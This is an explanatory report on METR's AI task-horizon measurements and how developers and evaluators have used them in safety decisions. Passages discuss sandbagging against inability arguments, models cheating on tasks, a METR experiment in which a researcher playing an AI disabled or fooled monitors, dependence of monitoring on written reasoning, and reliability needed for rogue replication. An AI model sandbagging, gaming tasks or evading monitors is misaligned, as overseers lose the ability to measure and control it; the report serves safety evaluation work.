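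By the winter many forecasters had become more cautious, but progress then exceeded their forecasts. In an informal poll in late 2025, METR staff gave on average a 68% chance that the longest 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, if METR could still measure it. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December 2026. Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

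Within weeks, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours was halfway to her central figure. She did not take that estimate literally, and she also looked at the results on individual tasks. METR's set then had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

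November's result of about a working week is close to the top of her January range, although METR measured it on different tasks. It also suggests that the March guess was too high, because a 40-hour horizon in late November that doubles every 3.6 months grows to little more than 50 hours by the end of December. Models of AI progress with many more parameters have done no better. Lifland and colleagues published forecasts less than three months before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, and even the most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be accelerating progress that much by November.

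METR's original trend line reached a task horizon of one working month around 2030. The projection made in November 2026 reaches it in June 2027, so the expected crossing date moved almost three years earlier in twenty months. A developer that had planned its security work around the first projection would now have about half a year left to finish it.

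## How evaluators and developers have used horizons in safety decisions

METR has used projected horizons to argue that OpenAI's next models would be too weak to cause certain catastrophes, and Anthropic once wrote a task length into its safety policy. Both uses began in 2024 and 2025, when the best models could do tasks of a few hours at most. In the safety reviews of 2026, the horizon is one of several pieces of evidence, and developers do not mention hours in their published thresholds for automated research.

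### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In August 2025, METR assessed GPT-5 before its release. It focused on two developments that could lead to AI taking control from humans: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and rogue replication, METR's term for a model surviving without human help. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and concluded that further incremental development of such models was unlikely to lead to either.

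METR defined an "incremental" improvement as one no greater than that from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it had access to. This made the conclusion somewhat circular, because the assessment would not cover OpenAI's next model if it turned out to be a bigger step, and nobody could know that before testing it. METR acknowledged the problem and stated its next conclusion for a fixed period of six months. It had already warned in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take "considerable work".

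METR next assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, in November 2025. It measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project an upper limit for OpenAI's models over the following six months, METR drew many bootstrap samples of the data, estimated the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models from each sample, and extended the trends into the future. It started each projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally by then. The upper limit for each date was the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay under 20 hours, so it asked whether a model with a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous.

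METR also checked whether its measurement was much too low:

| Case | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's main measurement | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successful cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes together | 5 h 15 min |
| Best result by any model on each task, combined | about 10 h |
| Worst-case projection for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
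| Level at which METR still expected low risk | 20 h |

The combined result is for a hypothetical agent that does each task as well as the best real agent did. METR used it to estimate the longest horizon its task set could measure, and got about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The worst-case projection fell between those two figures, so METR would have had trouble confirming it with the same tasks if it had come true.

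METR argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be unable to make researchers ten times as fast or to carry out rogue replication, the two things it was worried about. It did not estimate that the danger begins at 20 hours. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI would have to do almost all of their engineering with very little supervision. METR expected that, in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting an AI's code would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, so the speed-up in those areas would be less than tenfold even if the AI wrote its code instantly. Rogue replication would require a model to hide from police and fraud investigators while running a complicated operation, and METR thought this would take far more reliability than its projection allowed.

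METR also treated the horizon as an upper limit on what agents could do in practice. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organized a simple party. As a more direct check, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming tasks that it estimated would take a person more than 20 hours each. The model failed all five attempts at each.

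The case relied partly on information from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify. OpenAI said that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, that it had shared any technique known to improve results drastically, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's findings. It also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. METR's conclusion also set aside the possibility of a major algorithmic breakthrough or an exceptionally large increase in computing power, either of which could break the trend.

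Progress over the next six months was close to METR's worst case. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. Both are Anthropic models, though, and METR's projection covered only OpenAI's. METR also measured them on its revised task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2.3 hours to 3.6. Dividing by the same ratio gives just under 8 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 10 for Mythos Preview, so the projection may have held even for Anthropic. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, so three months after its report, METR could not have used a horizon measurement to show that the newest Anthropic model was below 20 hours.

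When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it decided the model's risk category itself, writing that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". METR evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also had little time. Eight days after METR first got access, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR's projection gave OpenAI and the public useful information, but no rule made the release depend on it.

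### Anthropic's checkpoint of two to eight hours

Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a test based on task length for its threshold on automating AI research. A model that reached this threshold would need at least the security standard for ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic also expected to need stronger protection against theft by states and a strong case that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own.

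Testing for the full threshold is difficult, so Anthropic chose an easier checkpoint, the ability to "autonomously perform a wide range of 2-8 hour software ...". If a model lacked this ability, Anthropic could rule out the full threshold without further evidence, but a model that had it might still be far from automating research.

Anthropic aimed to have the ASL-3 security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It would also publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the full threshold, but the policy did not require it to stop anything. These commitments were weaker than those in the first version of the policy, from September 2023, which required ASL-3 protections if a model showed early signs that it could replicate itself.

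There was no single day on which models passed the checkpoint, partly because Anthropic had not said how many tasks made "a wide range" or how often a model had to succeed. On METR's measurements, the longest 50% horizon passed two hours in the summer of 2025 and eight hours in February 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon was still about 30 minutes in November 2025. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 standard into force in May 2025, but because of the risk of biological weapons rather than autonomy.

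By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic could no longer use the checkpoint to rule anything out. Models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, and it relied on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR used its own horizon estimates as background evidence in that review. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

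Anthropic changed the structure of its policy instead of raising the checkpoint, to 40 hours for example. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, the company publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it argues how large each risk is, and provides for outside review. This lets the company use evidence that can't be measured in hours, such as staff surveys and signs of faster research, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell in advance what result would change its conclusion.

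### The measures developers use now

The research thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic's, do not refer to task length. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the High level for self-improvement if its effect equaled giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used a substantial acceleration of AI progress and the ability to do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

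The developers' tests don't measure in hours either. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI tested self-improvement in four ways. The model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made, compete in machine learning contests, replicate research papers, and solve problems from OpenAI's own projects. The last set comes closest to measuring time, because each problem had delayed a major project by at least a day. But the length of the delay is weak evidence of how many hours of work the solution took.

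In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on the pace of its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The share of research done by AI relates more directly to the research threshold than a horizon does, because the threshold concerns that same work. Only Anthropic can measure this share, at least until outside evaluators have access to its data.

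A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to using measurements to decide when development should pause. In November 2026, he published the history of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the huge amount of text it learns from during pretraining. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

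Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would miss any improvement from that later stage of training. But measuring loss requires no human baselines and no supply of ever longer tasks.

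So far this is only a proposal. A horizon may influence judgements made under the three companies' published policies, but none of those policies requires a company to strengthen its security, delay a release or stop training when the horizon reaches a set number of hours. Even Anthropic's checkpoint was a voluntary commitment that the company could revise.

### "Not capable enough yet"

Anthropic's checkpoint and METR's assessments of OpenAI's models both use an inability argument, which is a case that a model is safe because of what it cannot do. The reasoning is that causing a particular catastrophe takes certain abilities, and a model with those abilities would do well on a certain test. If a model does badly on that test, it cannot cause the catastrophe, whatever its goals are. METR's version adds a projection to cover models that do not exist yet.

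This argument is attractive because it requires little knowledge about the model's motives and little trust in the company's safeguards. But it works only if the test brings out the model's full ability, so a model that deliberately performed badly would defeat it. METR looked for signs of such behavior in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found none, but it said its evidence was weak.

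As models improve, an inability argument fails before they become dangerous, because even the high end of the uncertainty range has to be below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours, and the upper limit of each measurement is five times the best estimate, roughly as it was for Opus 4.6. A developer can then rule out danger only while the best estimate is below 20 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the argument fails more than eight months before the horizon reaches 100 hours, or even earlier if the task set is saturated.

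Once the argument no longer holds, a developer has to show that the model would not try to cause harm or that its safeguards would stop it. METR's later reviews suggest that the evidence for both is much weaker. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, but it relied on the model's limited capabilities to reach that conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the same risk for Opus 4.6 in March and based its view partly on the model's horizon and partly on the weeks in which people had used the model without a major incident. Evidence from use is available only after release, so it cannot give an early warning.

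METR had by then begun to assess whole companies instead of single releases. Its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to combine extrapolation with capability tests, evidence of real-world effects and information from the companies. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

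In one experiment from that work, a METR researcher played the part of an AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR (2026) concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models, because the monitors can read their written reasoning. This safeguard depends on models being unable to plan such an attack without writing it down, and would not protect against a future model that could.

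In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because it thought the model was not capable enough, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic published its next report in August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had noticeably less conviction in its "low" rating for automated research because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful goals, from "very low" to "low". In its case on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without being noticed. The limitations it lists include that these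 capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that this risk was low for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

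By November, the inability argument barely held for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold.

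METR also studied the pace of Anthropic's research directly, using a large amount of internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Nobody outside the two organizations can therefore check the evidence that now matters most, whereas an outsider could use METR's public horizon data to repeat most of the projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and disagree with it.

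## How the success-rate cutoff moves the result

METR's safety assessments report horizons at a 50% success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes at that rate, but only tasks of about half an hour at 80%. Anyone who sets a threshold in hours therefore also has to choose a success rate, and choosing 80% instead of 50% can delay the crossing date by about a year.

### Why METR uses 50%

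METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate, as Ord (2025) explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* When an agent passes about half the tasks of a certain length, both its passes and its failures help locate the curve. When it passes 99% of them, nearly all the information comes from a few failures. In a note on the method's limits, METR describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

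The cutoff matters little for measuring the speed of progress, as long as it stays the same. It matters more for judging what an agent can do alone, because an agent working at its 50% horizon fails half the time. According to the same note, some jobs are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes in them are serious and hard to spot.

### Horizons at other success rates

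On METR's fitted logistic curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of h has odds of (h/t)^β of passing a task that takes a person time t. To find the horizon at another success rate p, set those odds equal to p/(1 − p) and solve for t:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the expression in brackets equals 1, so t equals h. The expression falls to 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%, which makes t shorter than h. When the slope β is below 1, the exponent shortens t further.

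Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. The formula gives it an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 20 seconds. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes.

### The half-life model and its successor

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve with only one number to estimate. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves over each fixed stretch of work, as a radioactive substance decays:

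p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, so its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by that amount. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord suggests that this could happen because a long task has many steps, failing any one of them can end the attempt, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

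Ord's half-life model puts high-reliability horizons closer to the 50% horizon than the logistic model does. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon and a 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of 10 minutes. The half-life model fit METR's 2025 data roughly as well as the logistic model did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the predicted third.

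Human success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant risk would have left less than 1%. An agent could therefore fall far short of 80% on long tasks and still match people, which complicates any fixed cutoff. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for this reason that trends at a fixed success rate understate progress towards human-level performance.

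In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant risk in favour of a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the risk per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. Fits to METR's data gave a k below 1 for every AI model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

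| Success rate | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours | 28 hours | 49 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

Setting both parameters to 0.6 makes the logistic and Weibull curves look more alike than they are. When researchers fit both curves to the same results, the parameters differ, and Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is then only one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fits slightly better overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that the data are not enough to choose between them.

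The choice between an exponential and a logistic fit matters much less near the middle of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two on mathematical programming problems and found that they ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

A success curve cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works on a task, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A falling risk would help anyone running a long project, because an agent that got through the first day would be more likely to get through the second. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It would pass 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for all tasks, a 75% pass rate at one hour would mean only 6% at ten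 hours. The risk therefore seems to fall over time because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, even though it is constant within every task.

Zhao also tested whether a model does as well on the first steps of a long task as on the same steps alone. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through a chain of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in only 72% when another 24 steps followed. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Multiplying success rates from short tasks would therefore have overestimated success on the long task.

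Other models' success rates can fall faster or slower than a constant risk of failure implies. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3 30B, which passed 76% of short tasks but only 22% of long ones, where a constant risk implied 33%. Yet the average success rate across all ten models was about the same on long and very long tasks, at just over half. No single decay law seems reliable enough to estimate a 99% horizon from a 50% horizon.

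### The measured gap between 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons. If both keep growing at the same rate, the stricter cutoff gives a later date for crossing an autonomy threshold.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two horizons are not independent measurements. METR reads both off the same curve for each model, and the ratio between them depends only on that curve's slope. Equal doubling times therefore show that slopes did not change systematically from older to newer models, but not that METR measured the upper part of the curve well.

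The shared curve can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a new model does better on very long tasks that its predecessor passed only 20% of the time, and no better on the rest. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. If the gate uses that horizon, the more capable model would then seem further from the threshold.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Much of this gap comes from how METR fitted the curve. When METR, as a test, counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Giving all models the same slope puts the 80% horizon at roughly 1 hour 35 minutes, about a fifth of the corresponding 50% horizon, a ratio in line with the 2025 paper. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fivefold gap delays the projected threshold crossing by a little over eight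 months and a tenfold gap by a year.

### Are the published 80% horizons too high or too low?

Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at around 15 minutes, while Moss estimated it at 0.8 minutes.

Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. An agent might have an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, 95% on an easier one and 45% on a harder one. If half the tasks are easier and half are harder, it passes 70% of them. The result is below 80% because easier tasks can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while harder ones can lower it by far more. At a 50% cutoff, the two effects cancel out.

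Moss distinguishes the "typical" horizon, for a task of average difficulty, from the "marginal" horizon, for a task picked at random from those of the same length. The marginal horizon is the relevant one for safety decisions, because nobody knows in advance whether a dangerous task will be of average difficulty. In Moss's straight-line forecast, the typical 80% horizon reaches a working month in February 2029, while the marginal 80% horizon reaches it in October 2030.

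One of METR's main researchers replied that METR's method is already close to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all tasks, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty makes the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but still doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and, using the marginal definition, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably disagree because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates, while the statistician calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. Errors in the estimated times look like differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon.

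METR also concluded in a March 2026 note that its 80% horizons are probably too short. Failures on easy tasks make the curve too flat, and reasonable alternatives raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Correcting for errors in the human times would raise them by perhaps another 20%, though METR could not rule out an increase anywhere from zero to 50%. Fithian's comparison somewhat supports this conclusion, because the shared slope predicted results around the 80% level better than METR's standard method did.

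The evidence favours METR on the tenfold claim. METR also tried smoothing the success rates on tasks of similar length, which comes close to measuring the marginal horizon directly. Based on METR's figures, this put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as the standard fit. If the standard fit were ten times too high, smoothing should have given a figure nearer seven minutes. Published estimates still vary widely. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5, while the statistician's factor of two would imply 84, which is four doublings above Moss's.

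### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. Even 300 per band would give only a rough estimate, because an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about three of them and an agent with 98% about six, a difference that chance alone could produce. The tasks have to be diverse because a rare kind of problem may cause most of the failures, and a narrow set could miss it.

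Measuring a 99% horizon requires a task set with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks had a broken scoring program or an impossible instruction, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. Faults at this rate have little effect on a 50% horizon.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require very short tasks, because agents now come close to 99% only on those. METR says such tasks are harder to design and reliable human times for them are harder to get. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but this is an inference from those two trends. A gate at 99% would today depend on the choice of curve, which could put the 99% horizon of an agent with a 12-hour horizon anywhere from 20 seconds to 10 minutes.

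### Retries and the choice of cutoff

The right cutoff depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and on whether anyone can recognize a successful one. An attacker trying to break into a server can usually tell when an attempt has worked, and can run an agent many times if failures go unnoticed. Much research engineering is similar, because it is easy to test whether a program runs faster. In such cases, even a 50% cutoff may be too strict. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 20% chance of success on each would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

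If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the chance that all n succeed is p^n. But attempts at the same task are not independent, because they share its difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that such shared conditions make at least one success less likely than the formula implies, and success on all n attempts more likely.

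GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon show how large the cutoff's effect is. It always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table assumes an agent has an even chance on each mixed task, for an overall success rate of 50%.

| Result | Independent attempts | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of four succeeds | 94% | 65% |
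| At least one of twenty succeeds | almost 100% | 67% |
| All four succeed | 6% | 35% |

After four attempts, another sixteen add almost nothing, because the agent has already solved nearly all the mixed tasks and cannot solve the remaining third. A 20% horizon therefore overstates what an attacker gains from a few retries. Hundreds of attempts might still solve some of the remaining tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task would fail all six of METR's runs about three-quarters of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

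In some dangerous scenarios, such as a model trying to survive without human help, one serious mistake could end the attempt. If the model faced one critical task a day, it would need a success rate of nearly 98% on each to have an even chance of lasting 30 days. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach that rate on tasks of up to 24 minutes. Under the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, it would do so only on tasks shorter than a minute and a half. An 80% horizon is closer to this standard than a 50% horizon, but it is still far too lenient. A model that could copy itself would need less reliability, since the group would survive as long as each copy produced, on average, more than one other before failing.

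The same pattern that limits retries makes agents more dependable on tasks they can already do. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four times in a row was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent, it would be about five times shorter for an agent with a slope of 1. A model that could recognize which tasks it reliably solves, and build its plans around those, could keep going for longer than its average success rate implies.

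## How human completion times are estimated and how wrong they can be

A task horizon is expressed in human working time, so errors in the human times carry over into every model's horizon. METR gets most of these times by paying people to do the tasks, but it has only estimates for most of the longest tasks, which matter most for the horizons of the best models.

### Who METR times

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on HCAST, its main collection of longer tasks. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. It paid them bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than the others who tried it.

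METR timed the other two collections differently. Its own staff answered the few-second SWAA questions in a web app that stopped the clock when they chose an answer, because the usual setup can add tens of seconds. In RE-Bench, each person had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates all the tasks at eight hours. Participants could use AI tools, which may have made the human pass mark too high.

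For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA questions, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

METR combines the times of the people who completed a task successfully using the geometric mean. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one takes an hour and the other four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average. According to METR, using ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

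METR leaves out failed attempts. Many people failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the field. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early to move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because only the fastest people's times are counted. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two imaginary tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours, so only people who needed less time than that could succeed at either task. Both tasks would be rated at about four hours, although the second takes a typical person about 50.

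### When nobody succeeds

If nobody completes a task, or METR never has anyone try it, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with advice from an expert. The researcher can look at how long similar tasks took and at trial runs that didn't follow the rules for timing.

The contributor distrusts these estimates. Nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's timing conditions, so the main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor is confident that they were honest, but METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

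Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the human times for about 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 are estimates. Among tasks of eight hours or more, the share is 84%, since METR had measured times for only five of the 31. The original set had 14 tasks that long, six of them with measured times, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times. It also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. Most of the human times in TH2, the November 2026 set, are estimates too.

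The main obstacle to timing people is cost. METR spent over $150,000 on it for the original paper. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Tasks that take a working month would require five times as many hours.

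In 2025, the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated and was surprised to find almost the same trend. One likely reason is that AI models almost never solved those tasks at the time, so it made little difference whether METR listed them at 10 hours or 20. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later agents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest tasks at least some of the time, so errors in their lengths now affect its horizon.

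### Correcting for noise

METR measured how much individual times vary by comparing people who had completed the same task. About 80% of single times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which METR approximated by the geometric mean. A single time for a three-hour task would usually fall between one and nine hours. METR also checked estimates that researchers had written down before anyone was timed, and about 80% were within a factor of four. On METR's model of the noise, the geometric mean of four successful times is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

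Errors in task times can bias a horizon even if they are equally likely to be too high or too low. The longest listed times are disproportionately overestimates. If a task that really takes eight hours is listed at 20, a model that solves it is credited with a 20-hour task. This lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The errors also shorten 80% horizons, because long tasks wrongly listed as short add failures where the fitted curve predicts success.

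METR cannot remove the noise from its data, but it can add more and see what happens. This method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, using larger ones for estimated lengths than for measured ones. It made 200 artificial data sets at each level of extra noise and calculated the horizon from each. It then fitted the curve

horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ)

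Here λ is the amount of added noise, measured in units of the noise already present, and METR estimates c from the simulations. At λ = 0, the formula gives the observed horizon. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates to data with no noise, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon times e^(−c).

For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the 50% horizon on the fitted curve by a factor of about 1.6. Dividing by the same factor lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Overall, METR concludes that correcting for noise could lower the horizon by 25–40%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would delay a crossing date by six weeks to almost three months.

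The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates in a direction where there is no data. Even in the simulations, doubling the noise had effects ranging from none to a 150% increase. METR cannot rule out a correction of zero or one as large as 60%. In a simpler test, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours. This lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths do not explain why these horizons are long.

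Correcting for noise also removes much of the disagreement between fitting methods. Before the correction, the standard method gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, while fitting all models with the same slope gave 8 hours 20 minutes. After the correction, both methods gave between seven and a half and eight hours. A developer who uses the shared slope should therefore not subtract another 25–40% for noise.

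Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have raised only the newest points on METR's chart. That would make recent growth look faster than it was.

### The November 2026 robustness check

ErnestScribbler examined three weaknesses in the human times: few people attempted each task, METR ignored failures, and the lengths of some tasks were only estimates. None changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow.

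If METR had hired people who worked half as fast, every model's horizon would double, but horizons would still grow at the same percentage rate. Whether a model crosses a threshold set in hours, however, could depend on whom METR hired.

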